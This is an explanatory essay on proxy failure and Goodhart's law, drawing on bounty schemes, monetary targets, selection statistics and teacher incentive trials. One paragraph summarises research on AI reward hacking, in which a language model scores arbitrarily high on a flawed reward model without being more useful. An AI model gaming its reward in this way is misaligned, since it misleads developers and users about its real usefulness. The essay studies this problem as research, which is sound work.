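# Proxy failure in institutions and AI systems: how measures displace goals, and what incentives explain

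## Goals, proxies and the laws of Goodhart and Campbell

Proxy failure occurs when an organisation rewards a measure in place of its goal, and the measure then becomes a worse guide to that goal. The problem arises because most goals are hard to observe. For example, a school system that wants to educate children can count test scores, and a university that wants to produce knowledge can count publications. Once pay, jobs or funding depend on the measure, people look for ways to raise it, and some of those ways do little for the goal. Social scientists have many names for this, the best known being Goodhart's law. More recently, computer scientists have found it in AI systems trained to maximise a score.

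### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French administrators of Hanoi feared that bubonic plague would reach the city from southern China. Their medical officers knew that rat fleas carried the disease, and the new French sewers had filled with rats. The administrators wanted fewer rats, but they could count only dead ones, so they paid for those. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the city first paid rat catchers for each corpse and then, when the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, paid any resident one cent for each tail.

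The historian Michael Vann found the daily tallies in a French archive in the 1990s. He read some of them out on the radio programme Freakonomics: 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June. In Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), he recounts that after about three months officials discovered live rats without tails outside the city. They then found villagers farming rats for the bounty and a black market that brought rats in from all over northern Vietnam. Officials could tell from a tail that somebody had got hold of a rat, but not whether Hanoi had one rat fewer. John and colleagues add that when the bounty ended, people released the now worthless rats and the rat population surged. Vann's account to Gilbert does not include this detail.

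A social psychologist who replied to John and colleagues in the same journal argued that the count was not to blame, because the goal was out of reach. The French had built their kind of sewer in a tropical city, where it made an ideal home for rats, and counting dead rats could not have changed that. On this view, the villagers who farmed rats were accommodating a colonial power's impossible demand rather than acting out of amoral self-interest.

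Vann's history supports the part about the sewers. In Franceschini's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Vann describes brown rats arriving by ship and train, colonising the sewers and climbing up the outflow pipes into French toilets. So the campaign might well have failed even if every tail had come from a sewer rat. But people would not have farmed rats for their tails if nobody had been paying for them. Both the plan and the proxy were bad, and the proxy hid the flaws in the plan because, for three months, the large number of tails looked like success.

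Separating the two is hard even with better data. From 2007 the US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, paid hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail, and it asked Rob Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher from Auburn University, to monitor the pig population. He estimated that there were about 1,000 pigs at the start. A year and a half later, Freakonomics reported, hunters had claimed bounties on more tails than that, and the density of pigs had gone up. A local meat processor had taken calls from people who wanted spare tails. But a drought was also ending, and the post was giving hunters canteen waste to use as bait, which fed the pigs well. Because Holtfreter had estimated the population separately, he could see that the tail count was misleading, but nobody could work out how much of the gap came from bought tails.

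The story that Indians bred cobras to collect a British bounty is more famous than the Hanoi one but has much weaker support. In *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, Friends of Snakes Society searched records from 1868 to 1894 and found real bounties and repeated allegations of breeding, but no documented breeding operation or prosecution.

### Where the laws came from

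The idea behind Goodhart's law is older than the name. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton, writing about rules more than numbers, described the displacement of goals in bureaucracies, where officials adopt a rule because it serves some purpose and in time come to value following it for its own sake.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated versions of his law as early as 1969, but the standard text comes from a paper on assessing planned social change that circulated in 1976 and appeared in a journal in 1979. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He gave the example of schools, where test scores are a fair guide if teachers aim at general competence, but both the scores' accuracy as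 a guide and the teaching itself suffer if teachers aim at the scores.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, reached a similar idea through monetary policy. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats the two as independent discoveries, with Campbell's the earlier. In Goodhart's own account, reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks in the early 1970s began to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Each country, including Britain, tended to target the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relation to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed them in any case, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

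Goodhart presented the observation as "Goodhart's Law" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He has since called this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited empirical observation. His modesty is fair, because a relation that a bank picks for its unusual steadiness will probably look less steady afterwards, whether or not anyone reacts to the target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four variants of the law, not all of which need anyone to react. A collapse also does not show that the original relation was a fluke. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when statisticians gathered the data.

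Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr described the problem in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas supplied the theory that Goodhart's remark lacked. The relations that economists find in past data reflect how people behaved under past policy. If the government changes the policy, people have reason to behave differently, so the old relations may no longer predict the new policy's effects. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the critique and is a little more general, because the authorities also respond to the target. Once they have announced a target, they like to be able to claim that they met it, so they may adjust their own conduct, or hold back when they notice somebody manipulating the result.

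Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing in 1997 about audit in British universities, and drew on Keith Hoskin, who had put Goodhart's name to a similar sentence the year before. John and colleagues credit the line to Goodhart and Strathern together.

Goodhart said that a relation between two quantities would *tend* to collapse, but Strathern left out that qualification. She was particularly worried that good examination results distinguish less and less between candidates as everyone comes to expect them. This can happen even if no student knows less than before. Readers who see her sentence on its own may think that every targeted measure becomes worthless, but neither Goodhart's evidence nor Strathern's example supports so strong a claim.

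### The terms

John and colleagues argue that all these laws describe one phenomenon, and most of their vocabulary also fits the cases that matter for policy, science and AI. A *goal* is the outcome that an organisation or a designer wants. A *proxy* is an observable measure that somebody rewards, or selects on, in place of the goal. The *principal* sets the reward, hoping to steer the conduct of the *agent*. The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics. John and colleagues write "regulator" instead of "principal" to include markets, parts of the brain, and peahens choosing a mate. Their agents need not be conscious, or even active.

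*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly rewards or selection push behaviour towards higher values of the proxy. A bounty of forty dollars per pig's tail exerts more pressure than a certificate of thanks would.

*Proxy failure* occurs when a proxy diverges from the goal because somebody rewards the proxy or selects on it. A measure that was poor from the start, and that nobody has ever rewarded, is just a poor measure. John and colleagues compare their term to "market failure", which economists apply to markets that still partly work, and they likewise include small divergences. Proxy failure is a failure only from the principal's point of view, since agents can benefit from it, as the rat farmers outside Hanoi did.

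### Why principals use proxies at all

It would be simpler to reward the goal itself. John and colleagues give three reasons why a principal usually can't.

The most familiar reason for using a proxy is that the principal can't see the goal. Nobody could have run a continuous census of Hanoi's rats. Even a census would not have been enough, because nobody could tell from a citywide total who had brought it down. If the city had paid every resident for a fall in the total, each would have had reason to leave the catching to the neighbours. A principal who wants to pay individuals needs to count something that can be credited to each of them. Rat tails suited this purpose well because the city could pay whoever handed them in.

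Proxies are also limited by what their designers can predict. A perfect proxy would have to measure correctly everything that agents might do, including things nobody has thought of yet. Designing one would require a model that could forecast every consequence of every action. The officials who paid for rat tails assumed that each tail came from a dead rat, which was reasonable until the payments changed how people behaved.

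The remaining reason is that a principal has to choose between options, such as candidates or programmes. For the choices to be consistent, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, the options must fall into an order, which amounts to a score. The score can combine many considerations and can stay implicit in a committee's decisions. John and colleagues admit that some goals, especially social ones, do not fit into any such order. But a principal who wants consistency will still rank options on a single scale, and whatever the scale leaves out goes unrewarded. Adding more indicators can improve the scale, but it does not remove the need for one.

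### When pressure builds, and when it does no harm

A proxy that nobody acts on can remain a good measure of its goal for years. John and colleagues think pressure towards failure arises when two conditions both hold.

One condition is that agents gain, lose or survive according to their score. The more they stand to gain or lose, the stronger the pressure.

The other condition is complexity, meaning that many causes affect the proxy and the goal, and these causes only partly overlap. Some actions raise both, such as killing a rat in a Hanoi sewer. Others help only with the goal. A resident who blocked an outflow pipe would have kept rats out of a house but had no tail to sell. Still others raise only the proxy, such as breeding rats for their tails. The principal pays for the proxy to encourage actions that raise both, but agents compare actions by the effort and expense each requires per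 unit of proxy, and those that skip the goal often require less. Breeding rats in a village was easier than hunting them in a sewer, but it worked against the goal by adding rats.

Proxy failure does not require anyone to game the measure deliberately. If agents vary at random and the principal keeps the high scorers, easy ways to score high will eventually appear and spread. John and colleagues can therefore apply the same scheme to evolution and machine learning, where "gaming" is only a metaphor. They also hypothesize that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that the best action for the proxy is also the best for the goal, but they say this still needs rigorous testing.

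A proxy under pressure does not always fail, though, and John and colleagues list several reasons why. Sometimes agents cannot raise the proxy without also advancing the goal, as biologists assume of certain signals that animals cannot fake. Sometimes the proxy inflates but stays informative. If every student's marks rise together, the marks can still rank the students correctly, and universities simply ask for higher ones. A principal may also be able to tolerate some extra noise.

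John and colleagues stress pressure on the principal more than any other constraint. A firm that pays bonuses for the wrong thing loses money, and competitors may drive it out of business if it does not stop. Where a principal faces little such pressure, as in some public institutions, they expect failure to last longer and go further. The social psychologist who objected to their reading of Hanoi doubts that failed proxies put organisations in much danger. Churches have measured devotion by the performance of rites for many centuries, and they have survived even though the rites plainly do not make everyone who performs them holy. When a goal is that abstract, it is hard to prove that the proxy no longer tracks it. An organisation's survival is therefore poor evidence that its measures work.

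### Incentive analysis

Whether a proxy has diverged from its goal is a separate question from why the people in the system acted as they did. *Incentive analysis* explains an institution's output by what its decision-makers individually gain and lose from each choice. The analyst asks who makes the decision, what that person can observe, what they personally gain or lose under each option, and what they would therefore do.

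For the villagers in the Hanoi case, these questions are easy to answer. Each household decided whether to hunt rats or breed them. Everyone knew the price of a tail and could see that the clerk who paid it couldn't tell where the rat had lived. Breeding was safer and more pleasant than hunting, and a smaller rat population would have earned a household nothing, so we would expect households to breed rats. Incentives also explain why the sewer workers refused to hunt and went on strike when the city asked them to do the job, before it turned to the public. The work was unpleasant, and most of the benefit went to the people living above the sewers.

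The officials' behaviour is harder to explain. They could observe tails, and high counts made their campaign look good. Goodhart's remark about authorities who like to claim that they met their targets suggests that the officials had every reason not to investigate. Yet a health official looking round a village on the edge of the city found a rat farm. Perhaps he feared plague more than embarrassment, or perhaps he had no stake in the count. Answering the fourth question gives only a prediction, which somebody then has to test against other explanations of the same behaviour.

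## Selecting on a measure that contains error

Selection can explain proxy failure even when nobody has responded to an incentive. A principal who picks the highest scorers on an imperfect measure will usually find that they are not as good as their scores, even if none of them knew about the measure.

Suppose a foundation scores 10,000 researchers on their published work and picks the top 100. The researchers don't know they are being scored, so none of them can have changed their work to please the foundation. But some owe part of their score to a lenient assessor or a lucky choice of topic, and these researchers make up a larger share of the top 100 than of the full 10,000.

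### Why high scorers disappoint

Suppose a researcher's measured score is M = G + e, where G is the goal (the researcher's true quality) and e is the error. Assume that quality and error are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero, so a score of zero is average. How good should the foundation expect a researcher with score M to be?

To find out, look for a fraction k such that the remainder, G − kM, is uncorrelated with M. The covariance of G and M is just var(G), because the error has nothing to do with quality, and the variance of M is var(G) + var(e). So k has to be var(G) / (var(G) + var(e)). Since everything here is normal, a remainder that is uncorrelated with M is also independent of it, and it averages zero whatever the score. That leaves:

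Expected G, given M = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e))

If error varies as much as quality does, the fraction is a half, and the foundation should expect each researcher's quality to be half as far from average as their score is. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% by score average about 3.77 on the measure but only about 1.88 in quality. If the foundation could pick the top 1% by quality directly, their average quality would be 2.67. The error makes the foundation miss some better people, which lowers average quality by about 0.8, and it makes the people chosen look twice as good as they are.

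Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, which would give an average quality of zero. Stricter selection keeps raising the average, which would reach about 3.5 for the top one in a million. But the measure becomes worse at ranking the people who remain. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.71 across all the researchers, but only about 0.30 within the top 1%. A foundation that looked only at the people it had funded might conclude that its scores were nearly worthless, even though the scores had already provided most of their benefit in selecting those people.

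The foundation can check whether error alone explains its disappointment by having new assessors score the same 100 people again. The new errors should average zero, so the group should average about 1.88 the second time. If it averages much less, error alone doesn't explain the disappointment. The check fails if the new assessors share the old ones' biases, because then the second score repeats the errors of the first.

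### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts face the same problem when they estimate the value of several options and recommend the best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who takes the estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed by the chosen option, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and the analyst estimates each with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average from an option worth zero. With thirty such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.04.

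The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the others, but Smith and Winkler's original paper understated how much remains because of an error in their simulation. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that if the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. At three standard deviations apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

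The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that a decision-maker subject to the curse chooses sensibly but expects too much from the choice. That is right for the three options above, because their errors are all the same size and the highest estimate is also the best bet. It does not hold when some estimates are much less certain than others and the decision-maker ignores this. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would lose $20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. A decision-maker who picks the highest estimate will choose one of the losing options about nine times in ten.

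Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which shrinks each estimate towards the average for past options of that kind, and shrinks the uncertain estimates more. The formula above does this. Suppose that options like these have averaged zero in the past, with a standard deviation of $20. An estimate of $96 with an error of $100 then shrinks to about $4, while an estimate of $12 with an error of $2 barely moves. The decision-maker now prefers the second option, which is the right one. According to Arbital, though, the remedy assumes correct beliefs about past options and about the size of the errors. If those beliefs are badly wrong about some options, a wide enough search will tend to find those options. So the remedy is most useful to an organisation that has kept good records of how its past estimates turned out.

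In auctions, this problem is called the winner's curse. When a government awards a contract to the lowest bidder, the winner is likely to be a firm that underestimated its costs. The same problem affects trials of public programmes. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) shows that conventional estimates are biased for the best-performing policy in a randomised trial, and develops corrected estimates and confidence intervals. If a ministry tries a dozen pilot schemes and expands the most successful one, it should expect a smaller effect the second time, even if the staff work just as hard and nobody cheated in the pilot.

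### When large errors are common

So far, stricter selection has always improved the result. This depends on the errors being normally distributed, because very large errors are then extremely rare. Many real errors are very large more often than that, as when someone misplaces a decimal point or a paper gets a thousand citations because people are citing its mistake.

Suppose the foundation's clerks accidentally add ten points to one score in every thousand. The top 10% of scorers are hardly affected and have an average quality of about 1.2. The top 1% average about 1.7, a little below the 1.88 they would have averaged without the errors. But nearly everyone in the top 0.1% is there because of a clerk's mistake, and their average quality is about 0.02 instead of 2.38. Tightening the cutoff from 10% to 1% therefore raises average quality, but tightening it to 0.1% removes almost all the benefit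 of selecting by score.

These slips are all the same size, so an even stricter foundation would begin to pick out the better researchers among those who had benefited from one. If slips can be any size, a larger one may still spoil the selection however strict the foundation is. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. Power laws are the standard example.

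The tail of the error distribution matters because it determines how much more likely a better researcher is to clear a high bar. If the foundation sets its bar at 10, a researcher of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9 to clear it, and an average researcher, of quality 0, needs at least 10. With standard normal errors, the better researcher is about 15,000 times as likely to clear the bar, and this advantage keeps growing as the bar rises. With exponential errors, the advantage is the same at every bar, a factor of about 2.7 if the errors average 1. With power-law errors, the advantage shrinks toward nothing as the bar rises. If the chance of an error above x is proportional to x to the power −2.5, the better researcher is 5.7 times as likely to clear a bar of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to clear a bar of 10 and 1.03 times as likely to clear a bar of 100. At a very high bar, everyone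 has nearly the same tiny chance, so the few who clear it are practically a random sample of all researchers, with about average quality.

When quality is heavy-tailed too, the conclusion depends on which tail is heavier. If exceptional researchers are more common than exceptional errors, most of the people at the very top deserve to be there.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online analysis of this model, advises against optimising too hard when errors are heavy-tailed but says one can go "full speed ahead" when they are light-tailed. This advice applies only when the goal and the error are independent. Independence also means that the researchers selected are, at worst, average, because a huge error is no more likely for a bad researcher than for a good one.

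The same distinction matters in training AI systems. Developers often fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train a language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best-scoring model become arbitrarily useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The proof does not show that ordinary training will find such models.

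### The weak, strong and benign forms

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a set of theorems about the role of the tails. They also write the measure as the goal plus an error, and in all but one worst-case result they assume that the goal and the error are independent. They then examine how the correlation between measure and goal changes among the top scorers as selection gets stricter. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, the correlation goes to zero and further optimisation is useless. In the *strong* form, it becomes negative and further optimisation does harm.

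The weak form appears when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential. As selection gets stronger, the average value of the goal rises and then levels off. Replacing the exponential errors with power-law ones produces the strong form, in which the average rises, falls sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection.

A candidate with a low G needs a larger error to clear the bar than one with a high G. When the error follows a power law, the expected overshoot grows with the size of the error needed. Among those who clear the bar, weaker candidates therefore tend to have higher scores, which is why the correlation becomes negative on the way.

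El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb based on cases where the goal has a maximum value. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, it may be counterproductive to be more selective than the top 49%, and picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In these cases G cannot exceed 1, so a candidate can score above 1 on the measure only if the error is in their favour. The rule would count against almost every competitive examination if it applied generally, but their results for other cases are much milder. If goal and error are both normal and the correlation is 0.99, the measure stays informative well beyond the top one in a billion. When both follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail, the harm in their numerical example begins only at about the top one in four million. A principal would need to know the tails of the distributions to tell which case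 applies, but most organisations have seen few extreme values.

Defining the forms by correlation has an awkward result. In the normal case the correlation goes to zero, very slowly, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang count it as a very weak form of the law. Yet the average goal never stops rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore add a *benign* form, in which the correlation goes to zero but the goal still rises towards its maximum. They also redefine the other two by what happens to the average goal. It stays below some level short of its maximum in the weak form, and goes to its minimum in the strong form. This moves one of the earlier examples from strong to weak:

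| Goal and error | Average goal as selection gets stricter | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Goal between 0 and 1, exponential error, independent | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Goal between 0 and 1, power-law error, independent | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, power-law error that tends to be larger when the goal is low | Falls towards its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

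Other researchers use these terms differently, so it is safer to check what happens to the goal than to rely on the label. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), for example, reserves "benign" for a goal with a heavier tail than the error.

The main advance of the 2025 paper is that it no longer assumes goal and error are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi work through two cases. In one, goal and error are both normal but may be correlated, and the goal varies more than the error. The fraction in the formula becomes (var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(e) + 2c), where c is the covariance of goal and error. If var(G) is 1 and var(e) is 0.5, the foundation should expect about 67% of a very high score to be real when c is zero. The share falls to 62% when c is 0.3, because people who are already good then tend to have higher errors, and error makes up more of the score. It rises to 78% when c is −0.3. For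 all three values of c, the average goal keeps rising with the bar, so the failure stays benign.

In the other, much worse case, Majka and El-Mhamdi let the size of the error depend on the goal, so that the options with the lowest G tend to have the largest errors. The errors follow a power law overall. Selecting on the measure then favors large errors, and therefore bad options, so the average goal falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster if the errors have a lighter tail. Heavy tails are therefore not the whole explanation, and a principal also has to consider whether the worst options are the hardest to measure. They may well be for a funder that can check conventional proposals against past results but has nothing to check a misguided new one against.

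El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst-case example in which the measure's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, yet strict enough selection still makes the goal infinitely bad. This failure would be hard to notice, because a principal who checked the measure for bias and consistent accuracy would find nothing wrong with it.

Both of these are mathematical constructions, which prove that something can happen but not how often it does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a more concrete case, in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimates this drift. Across the 100,000 versions of the algorithm they compare, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, which most organisations would be pleased with. The version that does best on the measure scores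 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, while another version scores 56,539 on the goal. They say that so simple a model is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a good overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the highest scorer on the measure will do well on the goal.

### Four variants, and who has to act

The discussion so far has covered selection, which accounts for only some of the four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. Garrabrant first set them out in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, where he argued that they are different mechanisms.

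In the *regressional* variant, which the foundation example illustrates, selecting for a high measure also selects for error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most basic of the four variants because no inexact measure can avoid it. A ministry that expands its most successful pilot scheme will be selecting partly for error, and the central banks that targeted their steadiest measure of money probably did the same.

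In the *extremal* variant, selection leads to extreme cases where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A relief agency that used such readings to decide where a storm had done the most damage might get good guidance in ordinary storms, but it would underestimate the damage in the worst ones. The relation can also fail when the instruments are accurate, if an analyst fits a straight line to ordinary cases and the true relation curves beyond them.

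The *causal* variant requires the principal to intervene, not just select. Suppose pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another, partly because some are good at taking tests. A teacher who trains the whole class in exam technique may raise both sets of marks. But pupils now differ less in technique, so a high mark on one test is a weaker sign of a high mark on the other. The teacher has weakened the correlation by changing one of its causes, without necessarily misunderstanding anything or leaving the class worse off.

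Only the *adversarial* variant needs an agent who responds to the measure and whose aims differ from the principal's. Sometimes the principal's own reward creates those aims, as the bounty did outside Hanoi. In other cases the agent already had them and takes advantage of a rule. Arbital's example is a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3%, with "reserves" precisely defined. Accountants then arrange the balance sheet to give the highest figure the definition allows, which makes the figure a worse guide to whether the bank is sound. Falsifying the figure would also count as adversarial.

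Manheim has since acknowledged, in a reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, that the adversarial variant was less clear than the others and needed more work. One difficulty is that it overlaps with the other three, because Manheim and Garrabrant define it by who acts, and an agent can act by triggering any of them. If a bank's accountants try twenty lawful ways of valuing its assets and report the highest figure, the regulator receives a figure that is probably too high because of the optimiser's curse, even if each of the twenty was an honest estimate.

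## Diverting effort from work that is not measured

A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more of the week on what the test covers and less on everything else. This is effort diversion. It can make the scores a worse guide to learning and leave pupils worse off, even when the test is accurate and every mark is honest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. Earlier models mostly treated a job as a single task, which made it hard to explain why an employer who could measure results would not pay for them.

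### Two tasks and one measure

In their teaching example, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t1, and higher-order thinking, t2. A test measures basic skills with some error, and nothing measures higher-order thinking. The effort costs the teacher C(t1, t2) and is worth B(t1, t2) to the school. The school pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured basic skills.

The teacher keeps adding effort on basic skills until the burden of another unit equals α, the pay for that unit. Effort on higher-order thinking is unpaid, so the teacher stops when a little more would start to be a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work, so the teacher may still put some effort into higher-order thinking, and a teacher on a fixed salary will do some of each.

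Now suppose the tasks compete for the teacher's energy, so that more work on one makes further work on the other more costly. If the bonus leads the teacher to add a unit of t1, the last bit of t2 becomes a burden, and the teacher cuts t2 back. The cut is C12/C22 units, where C12 is how much a unit of t1 adds to the marginal cost of t2, and C22 is how much a unit of t2 adds to it. The school gains B1, the benefit of one more unit of t1, but loses B2 × C12/C22. The best bonus is:

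α = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

Here r is the teacher's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the test's error, and C11 is how quickly the marginal cost of t1 rises with t1. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the test is noisy. The numerator determines whether the school should pay a bonus at all. Suppose every two extra hours on basic skills take away one hour from higher-order thinking. If the school values an hour on higher-order thinking twice as much as an hour on basic skills, the numerator is zero. If it values that hour three times as much, the numerator is negative, and in principle the school should charge teachers for high scores. But teachers could then lower their scores without extra effort, so the school's best option is to pay no bonus, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

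The best size for the bonus depends heavily on the sign of C12. If preparing lessons on basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, C12 is negative. A bonus for teaching basic skills then increases effort on both, so the school should pay a larger bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom get their starkest result from a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. The builder cares how many hours the job takes, but not how they are divided among these aims. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, therefore gives the builder reason to put every hour into finishing on time. If careless work is worth nothing to the homeowner, the bonus makes the whole job worthless. With a flat fee, the builder works for as long as the work is agreeable and is happy to split the hours as the homeowner asks. The flat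 fee is the best contract here even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

The result depends heavily on the builder's willingness to do decent work for a flat fee. It fits the fact that home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality. But Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void a deadline.

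### Distortion and noise

A narrow test and a noisy test both lower the optimal bonus, but for different reasons. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) separates the two by describing a performance measure with two parameters, distortion and risk. Baker published a related model in 1992.

In a simple version, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks, a = (a1, a2). Output is f·a = f1a1 + f2a2, so f lists how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the goal. The measure is g·a plus noise, so g lists how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the score. The principal pays a fixed amount s plus b times the measure, and the effort costs the agent (a1² + a2²)/2.

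If we ignore noise for now, a little more effort on task 1 raises the agent's pay at rate bg1 and the cost of effort at rate a1, so the agent works until a1 = bg1. The same holds for task 2, which gives a = bg. The goal, f, does not appear in this formula. The principal can change b to get more or less effort from the agent, but this does not change the proportions in which the agent divides effort between the tasks.

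The salary only moves money between the two parties, so the best b maximises output minus the cost of effort. With a = bg, this difference is b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2, which is highest when b = (f·g)/|g|².

If f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), both tasks matter equally but the measure picks up only the first. The best b is 1, and the agent chooses a = (1, 0). Output is 1 and the effort costs 1/2, for a net value of 1/2. If the principal could specify the effort, the best choice would be a = (1, 1), with an output of 2, a cost of 1 and a net value of 1, which is twice what the best contract achieves.

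That share is always the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, which measures the distortion and is 45 degrees here. When f and g point the same way, the principal loses nothing, and when they are at right angles, the best bonus is zero. A measure can also reward effort that does not serve the goal. Suppose good teaching raises both learning and scores, while drilling raises only scores, but twice as fast. Then f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2), the angle is 63 degrees, and the best contract achieves only a fifth of the attainable value. Under that contract, the teacher spends twice as much effort on drilling as on teaching.

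Now add noise with variance σ² and an agent with risk aversion r. Uncertain pay costs the agent rb²σ²/2, and the principal has to make up for it in salary. The best rate becomes b = (f·g)/(|g|² + rσ²). With f = (1, 1) as before, the best contract is worth:

| Measure | No noise | rσ² = 0.5 | rσ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up both tasks, g = (1, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Picks up one task, g = (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

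A perfectly precise measure of one task is worth no more than a very noisy measure of both. A school can reduce noise by averaging more tests, but this can't raise the value of a measure of one task above 0.5. For the measure of both tasks, averaging four tests instead of one would cut rσ² from 2 to 0.5 and raise the value from 0.5 to 0.8.

The Lucas critique implies that a strong correlation in records from before the bonus does not show that the distortion is small. The angle between f and g depends on what happens when a teacher spends another hour drilling, and teachers had less reason to drill then.

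In this version of Baker's model, the tasks do not compete, and the agent does nothing without a bonus. A bonus on task 1 therefore leaves task 2 undone but takes no effort away from it. This difference between the two models matters for the evidence, because effort is diverted only if people were already doing some unmeasured work and the tasks compete.

### Paying teachers for test scores

In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to primary school teachers in western Kenya. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, compared 50 schools randomly chosen to receive the offer with 50 that did not receive it. Teachers won goods such as a suit or a tea set if their school's pupils in grades 4 to 8 did well in district exams or improved enough. The prizes were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, and 24 of the 50 schools won one. To stop schools from pushing out weak pupils,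 the charity gave anyone who missed an exam a low mark, which in most subjects was 15 out of 100. A pupil who guessed every answer could expect about 25.

By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula that decided the prizes. (A rise of 0.1 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) But about two-thirds of this came from persuading more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exam, and the rest from better marks. On separate exams that did not count towards the prizes, the estimated effect was close to zero. Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes did not change that. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but pupils' reports showed no difference. The prize schools did hold more exam-preparation sessions.

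These teachers clearly tried to raise their scores on the formula, but the trial is weaker evidence that they diverted effort from other work than it may seem. Glewwe and colleagues found no decline in any of the unrewarded outcomes they measured, and they could not rule out that the gap between the two sets of exams was due to chance. The results look more like Baker's example, where the bonus adds some measured work and leaves other work unchanged, than like the builder who abandons quality for punctuality.

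Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, ran a larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and got better results. They randomly assigned 300 rural government schools to three groups of 100. Teachers in the first group earned a bonus based on their whole school's improvement in maths and language, those in the second earned one based on their own pupils' improvement, and those in the third got no bonus. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement above a threshold, which was five points in the first year. The researchers set this rate so that bonuses would average about 3% of a year's salary.

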